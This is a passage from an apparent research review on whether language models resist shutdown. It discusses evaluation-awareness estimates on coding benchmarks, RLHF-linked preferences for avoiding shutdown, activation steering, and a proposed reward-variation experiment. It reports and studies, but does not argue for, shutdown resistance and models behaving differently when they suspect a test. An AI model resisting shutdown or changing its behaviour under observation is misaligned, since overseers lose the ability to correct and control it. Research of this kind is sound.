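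Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. After the shutdown exchange, the estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Real-use transcripts from a separate collection averaged 0.81, so these judges found the SWE-chat tests about as realistic as real use. The non-compliance rate on SWE-chat fell between those of the two benchmarks. Requests that came later in a SWE-chat session looked less like a test, but compliance hardly changed. Neither result suggests that looking like a test has a large effect on compliance, although the three settings differ in too many ways to rule one out. The judges' estimates also may not match what the tested model recognised.

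Such recognition could bias the results in either direction. A model might comply because it thinks someone is checking, or resist because it thinks the shutdown is part of the puzzle.

### Experiments that change the training

Researchers would have to vary the amount of reinforcement learning to find out whether it causes models to resist shutdown. Perez and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence of this kind by giving language models questionnaires. They found that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown, according to Davaripour (2026) in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*.

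That result is a correlation between the amount of training and models' answers to a written question. This kind of training rewards answers that people rate highly, and people may have preferred answers that sounded as if they came from a conscious being. The result is not evidence that interrupted episodes or lost reward played a role. Answers to such questions can also be fragile. Davaripour tried to make a very small Qwen model choose to stop rather than keep running by altering its internal activity. In held-out tests, this changed the choice in only two scenarios, and in each only when the two options came in a particular order.

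Cullen and colleagues came closer to what is needed in their work on shutdownable agents, because they varied the reward. But they designed their reward to make agents neutral about episode length, so the lower resistance to shutdown that followed doesn't show how much resistance ordinary rewards create.

A more direct experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with interruptions that they could sometimes avoid. One copy would earn a reward for each step, another would earn one only for finishing, and a third would lose no reward when interrupted. The copies and the original model would then receive the same signed shutdown requests early and late in unfamiliar jobs. If the per-step copy resisted mostly early, the completion copy mostly late, and the third no more than the original, the training rewards would be the likely cause. If all the copies behaved like the original,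 any resistance would have to come from the text they had learned from or from the instructions.
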